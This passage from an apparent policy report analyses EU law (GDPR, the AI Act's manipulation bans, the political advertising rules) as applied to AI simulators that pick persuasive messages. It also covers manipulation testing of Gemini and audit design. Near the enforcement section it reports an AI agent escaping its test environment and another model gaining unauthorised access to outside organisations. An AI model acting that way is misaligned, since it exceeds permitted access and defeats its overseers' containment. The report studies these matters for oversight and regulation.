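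In their 2018 guidelines, the national authorities say that targeted advertising usually has no similarly significant effect, except in cases such as when an advertiser knows that someone is in financial difficulty and keeps showing them ads for high-interest loans. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* suggests that profiling for political targeting could also have such an effect. Sorting voters by anxiety would be a good test case, but sending everyone the same winning message would not, because the party would have made no decision about any individual.

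### The EU's limits on targeted advertising

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, goes further than the GDPR in two respects. Article 26 bans platforms from showing ads based on profiling with GDPR Article 9 data, even if the user consents. Article 28 bans all ads based on profiling if the platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor. Article 25 also bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, but only where the GDPR and consumer law don't already apply. These rules bind only platforms, so they don't restrict a party that emails voters directly.

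Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising, most of which has applied since October 2025, does bind the party. It may use personal data to target online political advertising only if all of these conditions hold:

- It collected the data from the voter.
- The voter explicitly consented to their use for political advertising in particular.
- The targeting involves no profiling with Article 9 data.

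The party in the example fails the first condition because it bought its records. Even if voters had supplied the data themselves and consented to every use, the party could not sort them by inferred political views. Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertising in the EU in autumn 2025 and blamed the new rules.

However, the regulation leaves the party free to choose what it says. The party can run the same message search and publish the winning message on its own page. It can also send that message to all of its newsletter's subscribers, because the regulation exempts newsletters that don't select among recipients. In the British chatbot experiments, personalisation generally increased persuasion less than choosing replies by predicted effect did. If political messages work similarly, the EU has restricted the less effective of the two techniques.

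The restriction is still valuable apart from its effect on persuasion, because it keeps parties from compiling lists of people's supposed political views and makes it harder to promise different things to different groups. When everyone receives the same message, opponents and journalists can answer it.

### A proposal to regulate models of minds

*Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026) argues that the law governs data, decisions and actions but leaves out the model of a person's mind. They think harm can begin as soon as an institution trusts such a model. They imagine a clinic that simulates how Diego, a patient with depression and anxiety, would respond to involving his family. Diego says involving them would harm him, but the model predicts otherwise. His therapist may start to see his disagreement as a symptom, even though no computer has decided his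 treatment.

A *shadow twin* is a model of someone built without that person's knowledge or meaningful consent. Its maker could use purchased data, platform logs or workplace monitoring records. A campaign could test persuasion strategies on a shadow twin without making a legally significant decision about the person it represents.

Bonagiri and colleagues propose separate consent for collecting data, modelling a person, running simulations and acting on the results. People would have a right to know that someone has modelled them, to dispute the model's description of them and, where feasible, to have the model retired. Institutions would log when they rely on a simulation, and independent reviewers would examine high-risk uses, including political persuasion. Stricter rules would apply to models that help someone intervene in people's lives, however accurate the models are.

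Their criticism of Article 22 is convincing, but they underestimate the rest of the GDPR. Building a shadow twin of an identifiable person is profiling, so its maker already needs a legal basis, must normally inform the person, and will often need explicit consent if the twin reveals the person's health or political opinions. A party that secretly modelled named voters would therefore probably break the law before it sent anything, but the law would be hard to enforce because nobody outside the party would know. The SCHUFA ruling may also narrow the gap where an institution relies heavily on a prediction to grant or refuse something important.

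The GDPR's fairness principle could cover some manipulation too. As the Future of Privacy Forum explains, organisations may not use personal data in ways that are unjustifiably harmful, discriminatory, unexpected or misleading to the person concerned. Using a voter's email address to send her a message designed to exploit her anxiety arguably breaks this rule. But the European Data Protection Board's guidance on manipulation mainly concerns tricks that get people to give up their privacy, such as misleading consent buttons. The principle would not apply to a poster with the same message, because it doesn't use anyone's address.

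Most of the proposed remedies also protect the modelled person rather than the person targeted by a message. Bonagiri and colleagues define a cognitive digital twin as a model of a specific person. They extend their concern to group models, such as a model of "patients like Diego", when an institution uses one to make claims about an individual. This extension doesn't cover a party that chooses one message for a million strangers, because that party makes no claim about any of them.

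Two of the proposals could protect those strangers. An independent reviewer could ask what the party plans to do with its simulation, and a ban on political manipulation with such models could apply regardless of who supplied the data. Both would need a workable way to distinguish persuasion from manipulation, a question Bonagiri and colleagues leave open.

### Who would discover a breach

An organisation whose main business involves large-scale profiling or sensitive data must appoint a data-protection officer. The officer reports to top management, which may not tell her how to do the job or dismiss her for doing it. She can inspect the party's message searches and talk to the data-protection authority, but she can't veto anything.

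Other employees can report a breach internally or to the authority, and a 2019 EU directive protects them from retaliation. Under the GDPR, the authority must keep such reports confidential and can demand access to all the personal data and information it needs. Volunteers can request a copy of their own data. An employee who takes the transcripts for a friend's campaign becomes a controller herself, so the authority can pursue her as well as the party. These powers are strong once someone suspects a problem, but the GDPR doesn't explicitly require a log of every message tested, so an inspector might find little evidence of a search made a year earlier.

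A recent Norwegian case shows how slow outside enforcement can be. Norway is not in the EU but applies the GDPR. In 2019 the country's Consumer Council had the security firm mnemonic test what data the gay dating app Grindr sent to advertisers. In January 2020 the Council complained about Grindr and five advertising companies, including Xandr, which Microsoft now owns. Norway's data protection authority fined Xandr 92 million kroner, about €8.5 million, in October 2026.

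According to the European Data Protection Board's *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000 for unlawful processing* (2026), the Norwegian data protection authority treated the fact that someone used Grindr as data about their sexual orientation. Xandr had relied on invalid consent collected by Grindr, and the authority held that every controller must check for itself that consent is valid. A simulator company that trains on a customer's records should expect the same treatment if the customer never had valid consent.

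Rijo (2026), in *Xandr deleted Grindr records mid-probe, Norway's NOK 92m decision shows*, reports that Xandr deleted documentation about the data while it knew the authority was investigating. Xandr can still appeal the decision. Mnemonic could detect the transfers because the data left users' phones, but a message search runs entirely on the developer's computers, so no outside tester can observe it this way.

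Public advertising archives are more useful for catching unlawful targeting. In 2023 a Dutch researcher found from X's advertising data that the European Commission had targeted advertisements at people in the Netherlands partly by their likely political views. The advertisements promoted a proposed law against child sexual abuse material. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reprimanded the Commission in December 2024. An archive can show whom an advertisement targeted, but not how many other versions the sender tested.

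Governments have more freedom under the GDPR than political parties or companies. The regulation does not cover national security, and member states can pass laws that restrict many of the rights it grants for purposes such as fighting crime.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The EU is also renegotiating the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Its GDPR changes are not yet in force. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. The European Parliament is expected to settle its own in February 2027 (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). The two institutions must then negotiate a final text.

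The Commission wanted information to count as personal only if its current holder could identify the person, according to Jones Day's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2025). That would have made it easier for contractors to use coded interviews outside the GDPR. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the Council instead decided to keep the existing definition and add rules on pseudonymisation. The Commission also proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. An early Council draft removed that change, which EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

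The provision on AI matters more for simulators. The Council's text would let companies rely on legitimate interest when using personal data to develop or run AI, though people would keep their right to object. In *AI* (2026), the privacy group noyb interprets this as a presumption that companies' interests outweigh people's rights, even for data that people entered decades ago. Rudl is more cautious, describing the legal basis as shaky but noting that the ordinary rules of Article 6 would still apply.

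Even on the cautious reading, a pharmacy or social media platform could more easily train a simulator on its customers' old records without asking them. The right to object would mainly help customers who learned about the plan before training began.

The Commission also wants to let companies refuse people who request their personal data for reasons other than data protection. Turki (2026), in *Digitaler Omnibus*, reports that a European Trade Union Institute study concluded the package would weaken employees' data rights. Uber drivers have used such requests to defend their rights at work. If companies may question the motives behind a request, people who suspect that a company has built a model of them could find it harder to check.

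## The EU AI Act's bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerability

The GDPR offers little to someone who receives a manipulative message that the sender chose without using any data about her. The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) could help her, because it bans some manipulative uses of AI no matter whose data they involve. Article 5 lists the banned practices. Point (a) covers manipulation and deception, and point (b) covers exploiting people who are vulnerable because of age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025.

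The bans are much narrower than those descriptions suggest, because each has several conditions that must all be met. The most detailed interpretation, the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), isn't binding. Only the wording of the Act is settled, and the Court of Justice has final authority to interpret it. The Commission recommends reading the bans narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines.

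### What an authority has to prove

An authority that wants to act against a simulator has to establish four things:

1. Someone placed an AI system on the EU market, put it into service or used it.
2. The system deploys a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique (point a), or exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation (point b).
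3. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique or exploitation, the distortion and the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum counts this link as a fifth condition.

#### Market, service or use

Under the Act's definitions, a company places a system on the market when it first makes the system available commercially in the EU, whether or not it charges. This includes access through an API and downloads. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, so a developer that runs a simulator only inside its own offices can't avoid the bans by arguing that it never sold anything. The Act calls the organisation that builds a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer, and one company can be both.

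The Act doesn't define "use", but the European Commission reads the word broadly, to include building the system into a larger process and misuse that the provider has forbidden. The Act also applies to companies outside the EU if someone uses their system's output in the EU.

When employees follow their company's procedures, the company is the deployer, not the employees. An insider who runs a message search against the rules therefore seems to become a deployer herself. She might claim the Act's exemption for purely personal, non-professional use, but the Commission thinks criminal activity never qualifies.

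#### The technique or the vulnerability

The Act does not define the three techniques in point (a), so their meaning is open to interpretation. In the European Commission's interpretation, a subliminal technique works below conscious awareness, such as an image flashed too briefly to notice. This category will rarely apply to written messages. A purposefully manipulative technique aims to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice, typically by exploiting cognitive biases or psychological weaknesses. A deceptive technique presents false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people.

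The Commission says the ban can apply even if no one intended the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully". A system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because training rewarded it for pleasing people. Similarly, in the British chatbot experiments, the search for persuasive replies led to more false claims.

The Commission exempts incidental manipulation if the provider has taken suitable precautions. It is also lenient about a chatbot's ordinary factual errors, unless the system is intended for sensitive areas such as health or elections. A campaign that knows its message search favours false claims would therefore struggle to argue that they were accidental.

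Point (b) applies whatever technique is used. It protects children, older people, people with disabilities and those in a specific social or economic situation. The Act's preamble gives extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority as examples. The Commission adds that temporary circumstances such as unemployment or over-indebtedness may count too. Loneliness doesn't count, because anyone can experience it, although a system that exploits lonely people may still fall under point (a). The ban also covers targeting by a close proxy for poverty, such as the postcodes of poor areas, but the type of phone someone owns is too loosely related to poverty to count as one.

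#### Distorted behaviour

Under point (a), the technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Point (b) does not require impaired decision-making, since the people it protects may already find it harder to resist influence.

The European Commission takes the meaning of "distortion" from the EU's law on unfair commercial practices. An authority can establish distortion by showing that the technique is likely to affect an average member of the targeted group, without showing that anyone's behaviour changed. If the messages are so personalised that an average makes little sense, the authority can consider the effect on particular individuals instead.

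Under the Act's wording, a developer can break the ban through its system's effect, even if it never intended to manipulate anyone. But the authority needs objective grounds for expecting that effect, such as scientific findings or data on how people respond in real life. Running a message search creates some of this evidence, because the stored scores show how strongly the developer expected each message to change behaviour, though not whether it would do so by informing people or by exploiting them.

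That distinction determines whether the message is lawful persuasion, which point (a) does not prohibit. In the Commission's view, persuasion may appeal to emotion, but it is open about its aims, relies on accurate information and leaves people able to judge for themselves. Manipulation is usually covert and often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. Complying with data-protection and consumer law counts in the sender's favour.

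These criteria are awkward to apply to message search. The winning message may be accurate and clearly labelled as an advertisement, while its readers don't know that a simulator picked it from hundreds of drafts. The Commission also expects persuasion to include an explanation of "the AI system's objectives and functioning", which almost no advertiser provides. Taken literally, this would make ordinary AI-tested advertising suspect. That reading can hardly be right, since the Act's preamble states that common and legitimate commercial practices such as advertising are not in themselves manipulative.

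#### Significant harm

The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and it can affect someone other than the person who received the message. To judge whether the harm is significant, the European Commission looks at how severe it is, how long it lasts, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. A provider is not responsible for harm from outside causes that it could not reasonably foresee or control.

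The number of victims matters, but the Commission also thinks the effect on each individual must be significant. A trick that costs a million people one euro each would therefore probably be too minor for the bans to apply.

### Four uses of a simulator

#### A retailer tests slogans

Article 5 almost certainly allows a shoe retailer to have a simulator rank 50 slogans and to print the best one on its posters. Most slogans involve no manipulative technique, and buying a pair of shoes rarely does anyone significant harm. If the winning slogan is misleading, consumer law can deal with it without proof of significant harm.

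#### A lender looks for the message that sells costly loans

Exploiting people's economic situation is the clearest case for a ban. One of the European Commission's examples is an algorithm that targets advertisements for predatory financial products at people in poor areas who are in serious financial trouble. A lender could do much the same through its choice of words, by building agents from interviews with over-indebted people, testing 100 messages on the agents and sending the most effective one to real people in the same position. If the message works because its readers are desperate, the lender is exploiting their economic situation.

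Whether the harm is significant depends on the loan. An expensive loan that lets someone repair the car she needs for work may leave her better off, while one she will probably fail to repay could ruin her financially.

Causation is harder to prove for a message than for a loan. If the lender writes to 100,000 people and 5% of them borrow after reading the winning message, compared with 4% for an ordinary one, the search has produced 1,000 extra loans, but nobody can tell which of the 5,000 borrowers would otherwise have stayed away. This need not defeat the case, because the Act covers harm that is reasonably likely. The lender could argue that the winning message made no difference to 99% of readers, so it didn't distort the average person's behaviour. But the average-consumer test in consumer law isn't statistical and doesn't require proof that a certain share of people was affected. If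 courts interpret the AI Act in the same way, the lender's argument fails.

A lender might instead run the search on agents representing the whole population and send everyone the winning message. People in debt could still account for most of the responses. The Commission wouldn't automatically treat this unintended bias as exploitation, but it would if the lender knew that its system unlawfully discriminated against poor people and would probably do them serious harm, and did nothing about it. This gives a careless lender a reason not to check its results by income.

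#### A campaign tries to shift votes

The European Commission counts distorting people's opinions and beliefs toward the third condition, so a deceptive message that changes votes could satisfy it. The main obstacle is showing harm, because a voter misled into choosing a candidate hasn't necessarily lost any money or become ill. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that political profiling may not do significant harm under the AI Act, even if it has a significant effect in the GDPR's sense.

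An authority could cite the Commission, which accepts that harm to individuals can combine with broader harm to society and names elections as a setting where serious consequences are likely. It is unsettled whether damage to an election would be enough by itself. The case would be much easier to make if the campaign's messages incited violence against a minority.

#### A developer hands the winning text to a human sender

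In the last case, a company runs the message search on its own computers and gives the winning text to a party's press officer, who emails it to voters. The Act still covers the company, as both provider and deployer, because it has put the simulator into service for its own use. The press officer arguably isn't using an AI system, having received only a text. The party may still be a deployer if the company ran the search on the party's behalf and under its control.

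The company's best defence is that its simulator never interacted with voters. Point (a) covers a system that "deploys" a technique, and this one only gave scores to its operators. Most of the Commission's examples involve chatbots, toys or games that interact directly with the person they influence, and the narrow reading the Commission recommends would also help the company.

The European Commission, however, thinks the ban on deceptive techniques may cover people who see AI-generated content, as well as those who interact with the system that made it. If "use" includes making a system part of a larger process, the writing, scoring and sending could all belong to one use. Otherwise, a developer could avoid the ban by having someone copy the text into an email.

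The broad reading is more convincing if the same system both wrote and ranked the messages. If people wrote them and the simulator only ranked them, it is unclear whether the simulator deployed anything. Point (b) is easier to apply because it uses the verb "exploits" and because the algorithm in the Commission's predatory lending example only helps choose who sees an advertisement. A simulator that picks the wording for indebted people uses their situation in much the same way.

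### Whether bare weights are an AI system

Article 5 bans certain practices involving AI systems, so it applies only where the technology meets the Act's definition of an AI system. Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025) explains that the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A working simulator clearly fits this definition because it outputs predictions.

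Publishing a file of weights alone, like Centaur's adapter, probably doesn't breach Article 5, because the file is probably not an AI system. The Act distinguishes systems from models and, as *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) notes, places different duties on the providers of each. According to the Act's preamble, which guides interpretation but isn't binding, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. A download that includes ready-to-run software would be much more likely to count as a system.

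A model's weights become part of an AI system once someone loads them into software and runs them, and the bans can then apply to how that system is used. The Act's general exemption for free and open-source systems doesn't cover prohibited practices. But a university that gives away a simulator may not be placing it on the market, because that requires commercial activity. For openly released simulators, the bans therefore apply mainly to the people who download them.

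### What the exemptions leave open

The Act doesn't apply to AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The European Commission gives the example of studying how people respond to subliminal or deceptive AI. Researchers still have to follow data-protection law and professional ethics. Stanford's agent bank should qualify for the exemption as long as it is used only for research. Simile's service for companies would not, because it also has a commercial purpose.

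A second exemption covers research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service. The Commission accepts that developers may experiment at this stage with techniques that would be prohibited in a consumer product. Developers need this freedom because they can't make a chatbot less manipulative without first finding out what it does. The exemption ends when testing moves into real-world conditions.

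Simulators let developers do more under this exemption than it appears to allow. Without a simulator, a developer has to try manipulative messages on people to learn which ones work, and the Act applies to real-world tests. A simulator lets it write, test and refine thousands of messages on agents and stay within the exemption until it sells the system or uses the results to influence real people. A company can't extend the exemption to a live campaign by calling it an experiment, but an outsider who sees only the message can't tell how long the company has been using the system, or for what.

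The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on the purpose, whoever does the work, so it can cover a private contractor. A simulator that also has civilian customers falls under the Act, but according to the Commission this does not stop a security agency from using it for national security. A government could therefore have a private developer run a message search on the public for national security reasons without breaching Article 5.

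A government can't exempt whatever it likes from the Act by calling it national security. The Court of Justice has held that a national security purpose doesn't by itself release a member state from EU law. The Act applies to ordinary police work, and a ruling party's election campaign doesn't count as national security. But courts can enforce these limits only if someone brings a case, which rarely happens when an operation is secret.

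### Is the harm threshold too high?

The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the conditions together set a high threshold and that some are highly subjective. This criticism applies especially to message search, which typically has a small effect on each member of a large audience. A sender can profit from many harms that are each insignificant to the person who suffers them. A campaign may change an election result without harming any voter in a way that fits the Commission's main categories.

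The usual objection to a lower harm threshold is that it would cover ordinary advertising. Advertisements play on vanity, impatience and the fear of missing out, and companies have always kept the versions that sell best. If an authority could fine companies without proving serious harm, health agencies and cautious firms might stop using simulators even for harmless purposes.

Consumer law suggests that this danger is smaller than it sounds. The European Commission acknowledges that the EU's rules on misleading and aggressive business practices have no threshold of significant harm, yet advertising continues under them. An authority still has to show that the practice was unfair and likely to affect consumers' decisions. The technique and distortion conditions could limit the AI Act's bans in a similar way. But the AI Act can remove a whole system from the market, including its legitimate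 uses, so a mistaken ban would do more harm than an order to withdraw one advertisement.

Lowering the threshold would change less for shops and lenders than for political campaigns, because consumer law already covers shops and lenders but doesn't protect voters. But a lower threshold is also most dangerous in politics, because a regulator would have to decide during an election whether a party's message was persuasion or manipulation, and a government might be tempted to influence that decision. A more modest change would let authorities add up small financial harms across many people. The ban would then cover a trick that costs a million people one euro each, and no one would have to judge political arguments.

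### Banning a capability instead

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, became law in July 2026 and added two bans to Article 5 that don't require proof of harm. One covers AI systems that generate realistic intimate or sexual material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The AI Omnibus is separate from the GDPR proposals that are still under negotiation.

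| | Manipulation and exploitation | Sexual material |
|---|---|---|
| What the authority examines | The technique or vulnerability, its effect on behaviour and the resulting harm | What the system generates |
| When the provider breaks the ban | It supplies a system that meets all the conditions, even without intent | The material is the system's intended purpose, or a foreseeable and reproducible result that the system lacks adequate safeguards to prevent |
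| When the deployer breaks the ban | It uses a system that meets all the conditions, even without intent | It uses the system for the purpose of making the material |
| Proof of significant harm | Required, at least as a reasonable likelihood | Not required |

Even the new bans don't prohibit a capability outright. According to the EU's stated reasons, the bans should not stop providers from developing the ability to generate images. A general image generator may stay on the market if its provider takes reasonable precautions, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on reports of misuse.

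A similar ban on simulators might cover any system that foreseeably helps to select manipulative messages and lacks adequate safeguards. The forbidden output would be hard to recognise. A filter can often identify a sexual image from the image alone, although it needs more information to determine consent. A simulator may output only a score, so the filter would also have to assess the message, its audience and often the sender's purpose.

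The ban would also cover far too much, including the general-purpose models behind ordinary chatbots. The law could limit the ban to simulators above a certain accuracy, but that would prohibit the ones most useful to scientists and still allow less accurate ones that would help a manipulator.

This would hinder research. Psychologists might lose access to models like Centaur, or have to prove that they qualify for an exemption. A health agency would have to test its vaccination messages on the public instead of on agents. Companies might also stop sharing simulators with outside researchers who look for manipulative uses, unless the law explicitly protected this testing. The ban on child sexual abuse material does protect similar tests where national law allows them.

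Copying only the "intended purpose" part of the new bans would be more practical. The EU could prohibit systems whose purpose is to find offers that indebted people or problem gamblers struggle to refuse. An authority could prove the purpose from contracts, sales material and the choice of agents, without waiting for borrowers to be harmed. The EU could also require providers that host simulators for customers to ask who will receive the messages and to block searches aimed at the groups in point (b). Such a ban would not affect research tools. It would still do little against a developer that hides its purpose or someone who runs downloaded weights at home.

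### Fines, authorities and the first cases

A company that breaks any of the Article 5 bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, the limit is the lower of the two, as Jarovsky explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). A political consultancy with a turnover of €2 million would therefore face a fine of at most €140,000, compared with up to €20 million under the GDPR. Each member state decides whether and to what extent its public authorities can be fined.

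The bans have applied since February 2025, and the Act's rules on fines since August 2025. National market surveillance authorities, which check products for safety, enforce the bans in most cases. Member states had to designate these authorities by August 2025, but some were late. The European Union cites delays in setting them up as one reason for postponing other parts of the Act.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is solely responsible for systems whose provider, or another company in the same corporate group, also developed the general-purpose model they run on. It is also solely responsible for systems that belong to a very large online platform or search engine. If OpenAI sold a simulator built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise OpenAI, while a national authority would supervise a lender that used the simulator. A national authority would usually also supervise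 a start-up that built its simulator on another company's model.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, reports that the office was adding 38 staff and that the Commission had opened a confidential whistleblower channel. By September the EU had asked dozens of companies for information after a series of incidents, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

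No authority appears to have publicly opened a case under either manipulation ban. The Act's first major test concerns hacking, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office asked both companies for more information. Legal experts dispute whether the Act applies, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The incidents happened during testing, so the answer may show how far the exemption for work before release extends, which could matter for simulators too.

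Anyone who suspects a breach of the manipulation bans may complain to an authority, but a borrower would rarely know enough about her loan offer to do so. An employee who had seen the search could make a much more useful complaint, and can now send it through the new whistleblower channel.

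## Testing models for manipulation and letting outsiders inspect them

Testing a system before release and letting outsiders inspect it might reveal that it is manipulative before anyone has to complain. Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, published one of the most detailed tests for manipulation in March 2026.

### How Google DeepMind tests for manipulation

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people from crowd-working platforms: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. Each participant considered a question about public policy, investment or food supplements and gave an initial view on a numerical scale. The researchers then assigned about a third of the participants at random to each of three groups:

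- The control group read cards that favoured one side.
- A second group chatted with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of winning them over to one side but instructions not to deceive them.
- A third group chatted with Gemini when it had a hidden goal and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.

After at least five exchanges with Gemini, or after reading the cards, participants gave their view again and could act on it. In the policy experiments they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus, about $3, to a campaign group. In the investment experiments they could stake a smaller bonus on the strategy they had chosen. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious, as the researchers explained afterwards.

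Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. They used an LLM to check Gemini's replies in the policy chats for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, maligning other people, false promises and false urgency. They had first compared the LLM's judgments with people's. Gemini used at least one tactic in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when given only the hidden goal.

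| Subject | Effect of Gemini on views, compared with the cards | Effect on actions |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions changed more views, with no significant difference between them | More people signed a petition, but donations did not differ significantly |
| Investment | Both versions changed more views, and the manipulative one was best at strengthening views people already held | More people staked their bonus |
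| Supplements | The manipulative version reversed more people's preferences; the other was worse than the cards at strengthening them | No significant difference |

Results in India differed significantly from those in the US or the UK in 22 of 24 comparisons, whereas US and UK results differed from each other in only 5 of 14. Indian participants were more willing to act on their views about policy and health, even though the experiments strengthened those views less. A company that tests its model only on Americans may therefore learn little about the model's effect in India.

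The table does not isolate the effect of manipulation, because the researchers counted every change of view, including changes that followed from a good argument. The control group's cards were also one-sided, so the comparison measures the effect of a conversation beyond that of one-sided written material. In the policy chats, telling Gemini to manipulate more than tripled the share of replies with manipulative tactics but did not significantly increase its influence, so honest persuasion may account for much of the effect.

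Some tactics may backfire. Participants changed their views less in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it disparaged other people or made participants doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to fear and guilt when a participant was already resisting.

The team also generated conversations between Gemini and simulated participants, and Gemini used manipulative tactics more often in these than with real people. Akbulut and colleagues think this is because simulated participants behave differently. A developer that tests its chatbot only on simulated people could therefore misjudge how often it manipulates real ones.

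### Two companies' thresholds

Google DeepMind uses these experiments to apply its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a set of rules for handling dangerous models. The framework is based on "critical capability levels", which are levels of ability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes further precautions (frontierrisk, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*). In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025). The level remains in version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, which was published in April 2026 and was still the latest version in July.

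*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes the level as exploratory. The level covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour "in direct human-AI interactions", in ways that could lead to severe harm. Researchers can't ethically cause severe harm to measure it, so someone has to judge what a shift in views about an imaginary supplement implies for an election or a person's savings. Google DeepMind makes that judgment about models it wants to release, but it has published the materials outsiders need to repeat the experiments on other models.

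OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, which plays a similar role, in April 2025. The first version defined a critical persuasion risk as a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) now tracks only biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

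OpenAI explained that the framework covers a specific kind of severe harm and that persuasion doesn't meet the criteria. It said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for how models behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The decision is easier to defend than critics allow, because a threshold of convincing almost anyone is so far above the measured effects that it gives no useful warning. The British chatbot experiments found shifts of several points on a 100-point scale.

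But OpenAI could have lowered the threshold instead of removing it, since a small effect on each of a hundred million people can matter a lot. The replacement measures also apply mostly to customers and the chatbot. They don't measure how persuasive a new model is, and they don't restrain OpenAI's own staff or board.

Fortune (2025) also reports a complaint from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, that the new framework no longer requires safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are existing models that someone has trained further. This matters because many simulators are fine-tuned models. A general model could pass its tests and then become much better at predicting people after a few days of training on clicks.

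OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version when explaining the company's precautions for a new model.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company complies with EU and Californian law, lists harmful manipulation among the main risks the company assesses. OpenAI still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The company seems to have put manipulation back on its list more because of European rules than because it changed its mind.

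### What an audit of a simulator would need

Akbulut and colleagues tested a model that talks to people, and they say they did not assess models used as tools for other kinds of influence campaign. A simulator may never talk to anyone, so it could score zero on all eight tactics and still pick the most manipulative of 100 messages. An auditor would need four other kinds of evidence.

**Accuracy on real effects.** The auditor gives the simulator messages from randomised experiments that can't have been in its training data, then calculates the correlation between the predicted and measured effects. All the messages should be about one topic, so that this correlation estimates ρ in the formula for message search. The auditor has to correct for sampling error in the measured effects, which usually makes the estimate too low. If only half the variation in measured effects is real, a simulator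 with a true ρ of 0.5 will show a correlation of about 0.35.

**Gain from message search.** The auditor can also measure the gain directly, by randomly assigning people to receive the simulator's choice, a random candidate or the choice of an ordinary chatbot. This takes a lot of people. For a yes-or-no outcome, the number needed in each group is roughly

*N* ≈ 16*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

where *p* is the share who say yes and *d* is the difference to detect. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If about half of people say yes, a gain of 2.5 percentage points takes 6,400 people per group, and a gain of 1 point takes 40,000. A large company can pay for that, but a small auditor can't do it for every new version. The test can use harmless messages, such as reminders to return library books, although success with those wouldn't prove that the simulator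 can also sell ruinous loans.

**Query logs.** To learn how people have used the simulator, which a capability test can't show, the auditor needs a log of who asked what and which answers they received. Reading a random sample of projects works badly when abuse is rare. If 10 of a year's 10,000 projects are manipulative, an auditor who reads 100 of them has about a 10% chance of finding at least one, and one who reads 1,000 has about a 65% chance. A better method is to search for projects that score many versions of one message on the same audience, then ask who received the highest-scoring version. This search would also flag a health agency's vaccination campaign, but the agency could easily explain it.

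**Records of internal use.** The log should also include the developer's own searches and every copy made of the weights. An auditor who compares the log with the company's spending on computing might find a large unrecorded search, but a small model running on a laptop wouldn't show up in the accounts. It may work better for the auditor to pick messages that the developer or its customers sent and ask to see the rejected drafts. Secure hardware can make the log harder to falsify, but it can't record queries to a copy of the model running on other hardware.

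Most of this evidence is sensitive because the logs contain customers' plans and the agents may contain people's life stories. The auditor would have to work on the developer's premises or under strict confidentiality, which would give the developer some control over what the public learns.

### What EU law requires of the largest models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Providers of the most capable ones, those with "systemic risk", must evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes how to do this. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in another way that it complies with the Act. The European Commission says the code's chapter on safety and security is relevant only to the small number of companies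 with systemic-risk models.

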